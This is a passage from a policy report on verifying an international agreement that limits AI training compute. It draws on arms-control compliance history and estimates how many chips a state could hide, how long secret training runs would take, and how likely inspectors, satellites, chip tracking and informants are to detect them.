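| Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, 1980s | Early-warning radars only at the edge of the country | One large radar far inland | Satellites | None on the ground |
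| Russian cruise missile, alleged in 2014 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | A missile that Russia says had a shorter range | American intelligence | On-site until 2001 |

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons. The encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention* notes that the treaty has no formal system for checking compliance. The Soviet Union was already violating its terms when it signed in April 1972. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces the breach to a top-secret edict of 1971 that ordered the creation of Biopreparat. Biopreparat passed for a civilian drug maker, but its scientists used the new technique of genetic engineering to make germs more suitable for war.

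The armed forces had five laboratories. Nearly 50 other institutes and factories worked on weapons under the cover of Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. The Federation of American Scientists' page *Biological Weapons* puts the staff at between 25,000 and 32,000 at the programme's peak. The work went on for about 17 years after the convention took effect in 1975. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, ordered an end to it and publicly admitted the violation, but later Russian officials have again denied it.

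The Soviet government classified this programme more highly than its nuclear weapons, which were legal. Zilinskas notes that the word "biological" never appears in a two-volume study for which researchers interviewed former Soviet military planners between 1990 and 1993. Other governments had some warning, because anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and no foreign inspector had the right to check. A member of the convention could complain to the United Nations Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

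The full extent of the programme emerged only after defections (Chas, 2022). Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described an effort ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to FAS. When Britain and the United States confronted Moscow in May 1990, Biopreparat helped write the denial. Kanatjan Alibekov, the Biopreparat official who took the text to the foreign ministry, defected in 1992 and later called the denial a lie from beginning to end.

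Part of the Soviet motive was a belief that the United States was cheating. President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and reporters watched the army destroy its stocks, but the KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the work continued in secret. Voluntary openness did not reassure the Soviets. In August 1972 a Soviet delegation toured former American weapons facilities, and its leader complained that the visit was superficial.

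Zilinskas also describes a motive that better evidence about the United States would not have removed. Soviet biology was far behind, and the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted money to modernise it. Former weapons scientists recalled that he persuaded the leadership by stressing military uses, because the leadership would not have paid for medicines. Under a compute agreement, a scientist who wanted more chips could make the same military case to a government.

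### Iraq's undeclared nuclear work

As a member of the NPT, Iraq had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections by the IAEA. The inspectors' main job was to check that nuclear material at sites Iraq had declared stayed in peaceful use. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret uranium enrichment programme that eventually employed thousands of people. Some of them worked at Tuwaitha, the complex where inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared reactors.

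Other governments discovered how close Iraq had come to building a nuclear bomb only after an American-led coalition defeated it in the 1991 Gulf War, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). Baker lists four reasons experts give for why inspections were not designed to find secret plants. The negotiators who designed the inspections around 1970 expected spy agencies to find and report such plants. They also thought that most states could not learn to produce nuclear fuel on their own, that governments would not accept wider access, and that the inspection agency had no good way to look for hidden sites. The first assumption failed in Iraq, and the other three may have been true at the time but did not stay true. Baker warns that the experts offer little evidence for these explanations.

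Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, a second agreement that lets inspectors visit more kinds of site and take environmental samples, which may contain traces of undeclared uranium. By 2021 it was in force in 132 states that also had the original type of agreement, although the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of them had undeclared material or activities. As of 2023 there was no known case of a state building a secret nuclear fuel plant while under the protocol. Samples from three suspected sites did reveal that Iran had carried out undeclared nuclear work while under it. Baker calls the protocol nearly untested against secret weapons programmes, because so few states are known to have attempted one.

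No state has tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site under the original inspections. States that wanted a bomb mostly built secret facilities elsewhere. Close monitoring of registered data centres would probably push a violator towards unregistered ones in the same way. The Additional Protocol later gave nuclear inspectors more access to undeclared sites, but each state had to accept it separately and some never did. A compute agreement would therefore need a right to inspect undeclared sites from the start. The MIRI draft includes such a right, subject to the American and Chinese vetoes.

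### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range missiles. A large radar in the interior of a country could help guide such defences, so the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the periphery, facing outward. The Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The treaty provided for no inspections on the ground, but American satellites found the unfinished radar in 1983. Soviet officials said it was for tracking spacecraft, which would have been legal, until the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation in 1989. The Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the radar.

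The breach may have begun as a test of the rule. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) reports that the Soviet Union had already placed radars up to 400 kilometres from the border, which was arguably still the periphery. The United States did not react, and some observers thought this encouraged the Soviet Union to build the next one further inland. The United States also tested limits by covering missile silos while working on them, although the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement (SALT I) prohibited deliberate concealment from satellites.

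Satellite images showed where the Krasnoyarsk radar was, but the American and Soviet governments could still argue about its purpose, and governments could have the same argument about a large data centre. The dispute over the radar lasted six years and did little harm because the radar never went into service, whereas six years of forbidden AI training could do much more.

### The disputed Russian missile

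The INF Treaty of 1987 gave each side the right to inspect the other's missile bases and to monitor one missile factory. These rights expired in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of secretly developing and flight-testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and later said that the missile had a range of less than 500 kilometres.

American officials said Russia had split the tests to hide their purpose. It flew the missile long distances from a fixed test launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles not meant for use on land. It then flew the same missile short distances from a mobile launcher. Neither kind of test proved a violation on its own. The United States published little of its evidence and left the treaty in 2019.

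Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate but finds the timing of the accusation ambiguous, because it came 26 years after the treaty took effect. The monitoring discovered the missile too late to prevent its development, and five years of accusations did not bring Russia back into compliance.

A developer could split up a training run in the same way, training several models just below the limit and later combining them into a more capable one. Each run would look legal to an inspector who saw only that run.

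### Agreements that states largely kept

Baker cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons after promising in the NPT not to: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. About 185 states have made that promise, so just under 4 percent are known to have broken it. Of the seven, only North Korea acquired a weapon, and it announced its withdrawal from the treaty before doing so.

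The 4 percent figure makes the treaty look more effective than it was, because most members never had the means to build a bomb. If only 50 had the means, the share among them would be 14 percent. A compute agreement would have the same problem. Nearly all its members could comply without effort because they have few AI chips, and the outcome would depend on the handful of states that have many.

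The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty. According to Baker, neither is widely thought to have tried to keep far more long-range weapons than a ratified treaty allowed. Three of their agreements had extensive verification (the INF Treaty, START I and New START), and the disputed cruise missile is the only alleged case of a serious, secret breach.

The bans on nuclear tests have an even better record, with no clear violation. The main doubt is about a possible test in 1979, before the current worldwide sensor network existed. That network detected all six of North Korea's known tests. But a nuclear explosion is much harder to hide than a laboratory, so we can learn little about secret research from this record.

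### What the record says about a demanding treaty

Chayes and Chayes argue that governments seldom set out to break a treaty, though they do not claim to have proved it. They think nobody can measure the general level of compliance, partly because it is unclear what to count. For example, Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia.

Chayes and Chayes give three reasons to assume that states tend to comply. A state need not sign a treaty against its interests, and long negotiations give it time to work out what those are. Once the treaty is in force, officials follow it routinely, since reconsidering every rule would take time and anyone who proposes a violation has to persuade the rest. Governments also feel some obligation to obey the law. Chayes and Chayes attribute most breaches to unclear wording, a lack of capacity to carry out the promise,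 or the time needed for social and economic change.

One of their examples now looks wrong. They cited a 1988 study and wrote that the Soviet violations the United States alleged each year were all open to dispute, except for Krasnoyarsk. Those allegations included biological weapons. Pasechnik defected in 1989, and the biological weapons program turned out to be a huge, deliberate violation.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high but argue, as Fearon also did, that states choose treaties they expect to keep. They compare this to a school board that cuts rehearsals and finds that its orchestras still make few mistakes. The board might conclude that rehearsals are useless, when in fact the orchestras have switched to easier music. To judge the compliance record, we need to know how "deep"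 the treaties were, meaning how far they required states to depart from what they would have done anyway.

In their model of a trade agreement, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them. As the cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the deal. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.95, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to deter cheating on a cut of 5 percent, but even the threat of permanent retaliation is not enough for cuts above about 37 percent.

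Arms control fits this pattern fairly well. SALT I froze the number of land-based missile launchers at roughly what the two sides had or were already building. SALT II would have allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. START went further, cutting missiles and bombers by about 30 percent and warheads by 40 percent, and the two sides largely complied. Downs and colleagues acknowledge this exception but doubt that START was as demanding as it looks, because the Soviet political system was collapsing and its successor might have made cuts anyway.

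Their best example of a demanding treaty with widespread cheating is the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships between the world wars. Japan often broke the rules in secret, and the United States missed most of Japan's violations. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 percent heavier than announced, as was an Italian cruiser. The battleship *Yamato* was 95 percent heavier than announced, but it is a poor example because Japan had left the treaty before construction began. Two American aircraft carriers weighed nearly 36,000 tons, above the 33,000-ton limit, although the US Navy relied on a clause that allowed extra weight for protection. Outsiders could watch such ships being built without learning how heavy they were. Similarly, a satellite can detect a data centre but not how many chips are inside.

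Both sides of the debate cite the rules against oil pollution from tankers. From 1954 to 1978 these rules limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, and ships discharged 3 to 30 times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance became almost perfect even though the tanks were expensive. An inspector in port can see a tank but not what a ship discharged in mid-ocean. Ports could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Downs and colleagues therefore attribute the compliance to the penalty as well as the greater transparency. For AI, a limit on chips resembles the rule on tanks, while a rule on what the chips compute is closer to the limit on discharges.

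The MIRI draft would be a very deep agreement because it bans training runs that developers already carry out. The generally good record of treaties is therefore weak evidence that states would comply with it. That record is more relevant to Daley's proposal for advance declarations. But depth also depends on what a government would do without the agreement. A leader who feared superintelligence enough to slow down anyway would find the same limit much less demanding.

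### Breaches that the government did not intend

The explanations Chayes and Chayes give would apply to many small breaches of a compute agreement. They distinguish treaties that restrict only what governments do, such as a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, from treaties that require governments to change what companies and citizens do. A state that promises to cut sulphur dioxide emissions, for instance, needs laws, inspectors, money and technical judgement to make its power stations comply. A compute agreement is mostly of the second kind. The MIRI draft's 120-day search for chip clusters would have to cover universities and small companies, and many governments would miss some clusters without intending to hide anything.

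Unclear wording could cause other breaches. Developers might disagree in good faith about when changes to an existing model amount to a new training run, or whether several runs that contribute to one model count as a single run.

In China, local authorities might break a limit that the central government meant to keep. Local officials advance their careers by delivering growth and investment, so they have reason to protect an AI company that brings both. During a national campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. Poorer provinces now have similar reasons to protect AI businesses. Guizhou has attracted large data centres, for example, and Anhui backs the AI company iFlytek.

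Dodge and Hochberg expect Chinese companies to break a treaty because the Communist Party controls them, whereas on this argument they would break it because central control is too weak. Both explanations could be partly right, but they require different remedies. If the centre wants to comply, it can send inspectors who do not answer to the province, but if it wants to cheat, those inspectors will help conceal the cheating. China's civil nuclear industry, which central agencies supervise and the IAEA inspects, suggests that the centre can regulate a technology well when it considers that technology important enough.

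A foreign government that discovered an undeclared cluster would not know at first which of these it was seeing, but Beijing's response would provide evidence. A central government that had been deceived could close the site and let foreign inspectors examine it, while one that had ordered the project would be more likely to respond as Moscow did in 1990. This test is imperfect, because a guilty government could give up a small site to protect a larger one, and an innocent one might be too embarrassed to admit that it had lost control. It is still a reason not to treat every hidden cluster as a national defection, since doing so could end the agreement over a violation that both governments wanted to stop.

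### How many cases remain unknown

A count of known violations leaves out undiscovered ones. If other governments had learned of only one in four secret nuclear programmes, the seven known cases would mean there had been 28, run by about 15 percent of the states that promised not to have one. If all 185 states had run one, more than 96 percent of the programmes would still be unknown, which is very hard to believe. The known cases show that a large and determined state can run a huge secret programme for many years, but not that every state would.

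Baker gives two reasons to think few nuclear programmes remain hidden. States that build a bomb usually want others to know, because a secret weapon brings neither deterrence nor prestige, and only Israel and South Africa were slow to announce theirs. New leaders or new incentives have also led states such as Brazil, Libya and South Africa to reveal earlier secrets to varying degrees. The first reason is weaker for AI, because an AI laboratory, like Biopreparat, could be useful to a government while remaining secret. Its models could help to break codes, plan operations or design weapons without anyone outside knowing they existed.

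States seldom sign treaties they think are unverifiable, so the sample also contains few of these. The Biological Weapons Convention is an exception because the United States had less to lose if others cheated. It had already given up its own programme, partly because it thought biological weapons had little military use. Hardly anyone thinks that about advanced AI, so the major powers would be unlikely to accept a strict compute limit without inspections. If they did, the Soviet biological programme would be the most relevant precedent.

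## How large an AI project a state could hide

Biopreparat could do weapons work in ordinary-looking laboratories because it needed little that a drug maker did not already have. An AI project needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so how easily a state can hide one depends on how large the project has to be. A modest number of chips can train a model just above the proposed limit in a few days, but overtaking the best existing models takes far more chips or many years.

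### Declared and undeclared sites

A state can run a forbidden computation in a data centre it has declared to inspectors or in one it has kept secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification the same way. Inspectors have to check that declared computations follow the rules and that known data centres run no undeclared ones. They also have to establish that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips.

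At a declared site, inspectors know where the chips are but have to find out what they are computing. A secret site has to be found first, but it is then easier to judge, because nobody would have a legitimate reason to keep 10,000 unregistered AI chips. Declarations alone solve neither problem, and the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

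### Checking a declared data centre

The least intrusive check is to meter a data centre's energy use and estimate from it how many FLOP the centre has performed. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews this method among ten ways to detect violations, and warns that such rough measurements may catch only large ones.

Suppose a data centre holds 100,000 H100-equivalents and draws about 130 megawatts. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations (FLOP) a second, about 40 percent of its 16-bit peak, the data centre can perform 1.26 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, estimated in 2025 that Grok-3, a leading model of that year, took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train. A run of that size would use 36 percent of the data centre's annual capacity, and the operator could hardly disguise it as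 other work. A run of 10^24 FLOP, where the MIRI ban begins, would use only 0.08 percent. If an estimate of the data centre's energy use were accurate to within 1 percent, the operator could fit twelve such runs a year within the margin of error.

Limiting the connections between chips has a similar weakness. Chips training a model together exchange huge amounts of data, while chips running a trained model mostly send out text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore suggests dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. This would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code. At the speed assumed above, one group would need 285 years for a training run the size of Grok-3's, but it could reach 10^24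 FLOP in about 226 days.

Enforcing the lower limit requires closer checks, such as rerunning a sample of the declared computations. If the verified work accounts for nearly all of the available chip time, too little remains for a violation. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, applies the same idea to records captured from the network that connects the chips. Inspectors can check just a sample of these records, because finding a single trace is enough to expose a hidden run. If a forbidden run leaves traces in 300 records and inspectors check 1 percent of all records at random, the chance that they miss every trace is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent.

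Frequent checks also produce false alarms. The draft's design would screen millions of computations a day. At two million a day and one error per million, inspectors would get about 730 false alarms a year from technical faults. If they ignored these, a violator could pass off traces of its violations as malfunctions, and if they treated each one as a breach, the agreement would soon collapse. The draft therefore calls for tests that identify common errors in advance and an agreed procedure for investigating the rest.

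### Finding a secret site

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which infrared cameras on satellites can detect. By the earlier figures, a site of 10,000 chips draws about 13 MW, roughly the average demand of 10,000 American homes. A site of 100,000 chips draws 130 MW, and one of 500,000 draws 650 MW, more than half the output of a large nuclear reactor. The smallest of these sites could pass for an ordinary factory, but the largest would need major cooling equipment and either major power lines or its own power station.

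Satellite images work best alongside other evidence, such as building permits, which a government would not publish for a secret site. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes the images as one more layer of information and notes that Epoch AI combines them with permits and other public documents to follow large American data centres.

Wasil and colleagues add customs records, large payments for equipment and reports from insiders. None of these is reliable alone, because a state can hide a building or disguise its purpose, buy through shell companies, make its own chips, and tell few people about the project. Harack and colleagues likewise expect that methods that don't require a country's cooperation would reveal its AI activity in broad terms, such as its investment in chips and power, but little about what it computes.

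Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings, because the supply chain is narrow and a hidden data centre is useless without chips. Inspectors would establish how many chips factories have made, subtract those that have worn out or are in declared data centres, and look for the rest. They could start at the factories, since probably only two or three plants can run the process used to make most AI chips. There they could film production and count components at each stage, including discarded defective ones.

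Subtracting the existing chips that inspectors can account for from the world total would show how many are missing, but the result has to be extremely accurate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts 660,000 H100-equivalents at roughly 3 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a total of around 22 million. An error of 1 percent would be about 220,000 H100-equivalents. To be sure that nobody had hidden 10,000, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.95 percent of the stock.

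A staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, but stresses that nobody knows. The upper figure is 2.3 percent of the stock at the end of 2025. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a proposed agreement between the United States and China, report that about 99 percent of AI computing power sits in large data centres that governments could declare. The other 1 percent would be about 220,000 H100-equivalents, near the middle of the guessed range.

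### How much informants would reveal

Informants are the most natural backup to satellites and chip records because they can expose a secret project however well its building is hidden, but the Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that this may take many years. The programme had at least 25,000 staff at its peak, and 18 years passed between the edict of 1971 and Pasechnik's defection. If the average staff was half the peak, it accumulated about 225,000 person-years of work before an insider gave the West a full account. At that rate, a project with 1,000 staff would have less than a 0.5% chance a year of being exposed this way.

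The Soviet case is a poor basis for a forecast because it is only one case and Soviet citizens could seldom travel abroad. AI researchers change employers, have colleagues in other countries and can copy evidence onto a small device. Other states can also reward informants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, pays them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected as a result of their information. But a government that prepares for these risks will choose loyal people, watch them and stop them from leaving the country.

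### Which methods exist now

Baker and colleagues identify six "layers" of verification, each of which could, if complete, provide separate evidence of compliance.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chips keep traces of their own activity | Some versions are common, but rivals could not yet trust them | A state may not trust the supplier, and older chips may need replacing |
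| Network taps | Devices that both sides have checked record data passing between chips | Needs development | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chips |
| Power meters and other sensors | Measurements show whether the declared work adds up to the total | Needs development | The analysis probably needs a separate, trusted group of computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Ready | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
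| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | Nearly ready | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | In use | Third parties cannot easily check the evidence |

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but they expect that a determined state could get around the three technical layers until much more research and testing is done. They based these conclusions on earlier literature, their own analysis and interviews with 18 experts, because nobody has yet tested the complete system against a hostile government.

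They also consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. A state with 10,000 chips could exceed the MIRI limit in three days, so their cautious optimism about projects near the frontier may not extend to every breach of the limit.

Scher and Thiergart similarly find that inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but that most other methods need years of development. A secure processor that monitors an AI chip from outside could be ready in under two years, and engineers could attach it to existing chips. Timed signals between a chip and servers around the world could also show roughly where the chip is, but a state that extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of their work, published in March 2026, still lists better protection against tampering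 as a requirement for this method.

States that signed an agreement tomorrow would therefore have to rely at first on inspectors, informants and spies, who could at least investigate hidden sites as well as declared ones.

### What hidden chips could do

The consequences differ greatly between the low and high ends of MIRI's guess. The table uses the same assumptions about speed and power as before, and its last column shows a run ten times the size of Grok-3's.

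| Hidden H100-equivalents | Power | 10^24 FLOP | 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok-3) | 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 3 days | 3.6 years | 36 years |
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 7 hours | 133 days | 3.6 years |
| 500,000 | 650 MW | 1.4 hours | 27 days | 266 days |

Breaking the limit is much easier to hide than matching the frontier. With 10,000 chips, a state could exceed 10^24 FLOP in about three days, using a building that draws no more power than a factory. But the resulting model would be much weaker than the best models of 2025, which other countries could still legally run. Even matching Grok-3 would not give the state a lead, because developers have since built stronger models. To gain an advantage by training from scratch, it would need a model well beyond Grok-3, which 10,000 chips could not train soon enough to be useful.

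This is reassuring only if the number of chips is towards the lower end of the guess. With 500,000 chips, a state could match Grok-3 in a month and complete a run ten times larger in under nine months. Scher and colleagues assume less precise arithmetic, which lets an H100 do about two and a half times as much useful work as the table assumes. On that assumption, all the times in the table would fall by about 60%, and 10,000 chips would match Grok-3 in a year and a half.

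A secret project also gains more under some agreements than others. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a plan in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040 while large projects continue openly. Rodriguez and Cox say that, under this plan, a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. Under the MIRI draft there would be no such open projects, so a slow secret project could eventually take the lead. *Additional research for Plan A*, which discusses gaps in the work behind *AI 2040*, acknowledges substantial uncertainty about what secret projects could achieve.

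### Combining several methods

Several weak detection methods can together make detection likely. If five independent methods each have a 30 percent chance of exposing a site within a year, the chance that all five miss it is 0.7^5, or 17 percent, so the chance that at least one exposes it is 83 percent. That would deter a government that complies when the chance of being caught is at least 25 percent, as in the earlier example with G = 10 and L = 30. It would not deter the government in the example with G = 100 and L = 10, where the required chance was 91 percent.

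The five detection methods would probably not be independent, because a government that is good at secrecy may hide the building, the purchases and the staff equally well. Suppose the government is equally likely to be careful, giving each method a 10 percent chance of success, or careless, giving each a 50 percent chance. Each method still works 30 percent of the time on average, but the chance that at least one works is 69 percent, compared with 83 percent if the methods were independent. If all five always succeeded or failed together, it would be 30 percent.

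Adding a different kind of detection method may help more than improving an existing one. A better satellite camera will not reveal chips in a building that looks like a warehouse, but a chip factory's production records might show that some chips are unaccounted for.

The chance of detection also depends on how long the state has to stay hidden. If the five independent methods work at a steady rate, the chance that they expose the site during a single run is:

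| Run | Duration | Chance of detection during the run |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP on 10,000 chips | 3 days | 1% |
| Grok-3 on 500,000 chips | 27 days | 12% |
| Grok-3 on 100,000 chips | 133 days | 48% |
| Grok-3 on 10,000 chips | 3.6 years | Over 99% |

These figures are too low for the large sites, because a site that draws 650 MW is easier to find than one that draws 13 MW. A state would also need months or years to collect the chips and build the site before it could start training, and someone might notice during that time. But the figures still show that a large hidden stock of chips allows a violator to do a bigger training run and leaves others less time to discover it.

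### Smuggled chips

The best evidence on how well governments can track AI chips comes from American export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's total.

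Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling into China in two ways. For one estimate, it added up the shipments that prosecutors and journalists had reported as smuggled, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for undiscovered cases. Its median assumption was that about a quarter of the smuggling had been discovered. For the other, it estimated how many dealers sold restricted chips inside China and how many chips each of them sold. The two estimates overlap, but both rely on guesses about undiscovered smuggling.

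For a compute agreement, the width of Epoch AI's range matters more than its median. The upper and lower figures differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, more than twice the top of the MIRI guess. Unless intelligence services know much more than the public does, they could not detect a hidden stock of 500,000 by subtracting China's declared chips from their estimate of its total. Epoch AI's median figure for 2025 alone, 480,000, is close to the top of the MIRI guess.

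Smuggled chips are not necessarily hidden from the Chinese government, however. China does not forbid their sale, and dealers have talked to American reporters about their business. Many of the chips are probably in commercial data centres that an inspector could visit. Beijing could order the owners to register them if it wanted to comply, but it could also cheat by registering only some, and foreign sales records would not contradict its declaration.

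The smuggling cases also show that detection can work, though often slowly. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, the Singaporean company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved that the rest went to China. US prosecutors have accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, but that case is also unproven.

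Customs records provide another check, because two countries record the same trade. China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported exporting $0.6 billion of servers to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* presents this gap as consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Public documents reveal much less about individual chips. C4ADS (2026), an American organisation that investigates illicit networks, searched six months of Chinese purchasing records and found universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips. It also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. C4ADS says these findings almost certainly understate the trade.

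Nobody designed the export controls to count chips, so they are an imperfect test. Under an agreement, China would have promised access to its data centres, and exporting countries would share records. On the other hand, companies do most of the smuggling for profit, whereas a government running a secret laboratory could use its intelligence services to protect shipments.

Export controls also have mixed effects on verification. They keep chips concentrated in fewer countries, which Scher and Thiergart count as an advantage because fewer governments have to take part. But they also encourage smuggling, which leaves none of the records that a legal sale does. IFP, an American think tank, counts 250,000 H200 chips that Nvidia had made for China after Washington loosened the rules. Inspectors could trace those more easily than the same number bought through middlemen. According to ChinaTalk's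 *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, enforcing the controls would require something like the rules that make banks identify their customers.

### Chinese production and older stocks

China can also make its own AI chips, which leave no customs records. Its production is still limited. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* points to restrictions on chipmaking equipment and to unstable, poorly documented software. A shortage of advanced memory also limits how many processors Chinese companies can turn into finished AI chips. Domestic chips probably make up only about a quarter of the computing power China acquires in 2026, with legally imported Nvidia chips making up most of the rest.

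That share will probably rise as Chinese companies produce more memory. Inspectors inside the factories could count new chips, and MIRI expects them to find effectively all of these. But they would have to take the number made before they arrived largely on trust, unless they could check it against factory records, deliveries of materials and electricity use.

A state that expected an agreement could also hide chips during the negotiations, before any inspector had the right to look for them. A freeze on moving chips, or an exchange of sales data, would therefore be more useful at the start of negotiations than after the signing.

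The same problem exists in the United States, which has far more chips to count. IFP estimates that about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power is there. By Epoch AI's figures, that would be about 16 million H100-equivalents, compared with roughly 2 million in China. American records are probably much better than China's, and journalists and courts can expose more. But if each country left 1 percent of its chips unaccounted for, the United States could hide about 160,000 H100-equivalents and China about 20,000.

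### Training spread over many sites

A state could divide 100,000 chips among ten sites of 10,000 and connect them over long-distance cables. Each site would draw 13 MW, compared with 130 MW for a single site holding all the chips. Harack and colleagues conclude that if this worked with little loss of speed, inspectors would have to monitor small data centres as well as large ones. Scher and Thiergart expect the same problem with sites of about 5,000 chips. They expect cheaters to use this method because a ban would make large sites too conspicuous.

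But more sites also give inspectors more to find. If each of the ten has a 10 percent chance of discovery in a year, the chance that inspectors find at least one is 65 percent. Spreading the project out reduces the risk of exposure only if one large site would have a higher chance than 65 percent of being found. Each extra site also needs builders, guards and technicians, and the traffic between sites may attract attention. Finding one site would show that the state was cheating, even though it would not reveal where the others were.

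Distributed training is more worrying at the upper end of the MIRI guess than at the lower end. A state with 10,000 chips can already keep them in a fairly ordinary building. A state with 500,000 could avoid a conspicuous 650 MW site by using fifty small ones, but it would have to keep all fifty secret.

### Building on an existing model

The times in the earlier table are for a violator that trains a model from scratch. It could avoid most of that work by starting with a model it already has, or one it has downloaded or stolen, and training it further.

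Chips intended for running AI models can also help develop them. IFP's *The H20 Problem* explains that developers use these chips to generate training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Giving a model more computing power while it works on a problem can also improve its answers, and a limit on training still allows this.

At the speed assumed here, 10,000 chips would reach the MIRI draft's limit on further training (10^23 FLOP) in about seven hours, and 1,000 chips would take about three days. A much larger improvement using 10^25 FLOP would take 10,000 chips 29 days. A state with access to a leading model could therefore improve it secretly even if chip counts kept the project small.

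The violator's gain is less clear, because further training may bring diminishing improvements without a better model to start from. Still, this weakness is more serious than the risk of a small new model, since the violator starts at the frontier instead of far behind it. Protecting the parameters of leading models against theft would deny this advantage to states that do not already have such a model, but not to the United States or China, whose companies have strong models of their own.

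### Better algorithms

Even a perfect count of chips becomes less reassuring as algorithms improve. RAND reports that between 2012 and 2023, the compute language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. That is a gain of about 2.8 times a year, close to the threefold gain Scher and colleagues assume. The next table shows how long 10,000 chips would need to match Grok-3 if progress continued at the threefold rate, or at a third of that pace.

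| Years after the agreement begins | Threefold gain each year | A third of that pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 years | 3.6 years |
| 2 | 148 days | 640 days |
| 4 | 16 days | 308 days |

MIRI guesses that the slower pace would result if the 500 most important researchers stopped working on frontier AI. So whether the hidden 10,000 chips remain a minor problem for years depends on the agreement's control of research as well as chips.

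Hidden chips wear out, and the owner could not easily replace them. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, about a third would be gone after four years. But even if algorithms improved at the slower pace, each remaining chip would by then be more than four times as productive, so the secret project would still grow stronger.

Limits on chips may do little to slow this research. MIRI cites early work that found researchers had developed about two-thirds of the recent AI innovations it examined with less computing power than 16 H100s provide, so the limits would hinder only about a third. That figure may understate the limits' effect, because developers usually have to test an idea on a large model before they know that it works. Inspectors would see the code for larger declared runs, so a secret project would have to do such tests on hidden chips.

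One reader of *AI 2040* argued that if researchers remained free to publish, somebody would probably find a way to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would defeat any limit on large data centres. Another replied that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. A third pointed out that if the American and Chinese governments both knew of such a method, each could use it in secret and would be better equipped to do so than any private group. The agreement would then depend on whether each government was afraid to run the system.

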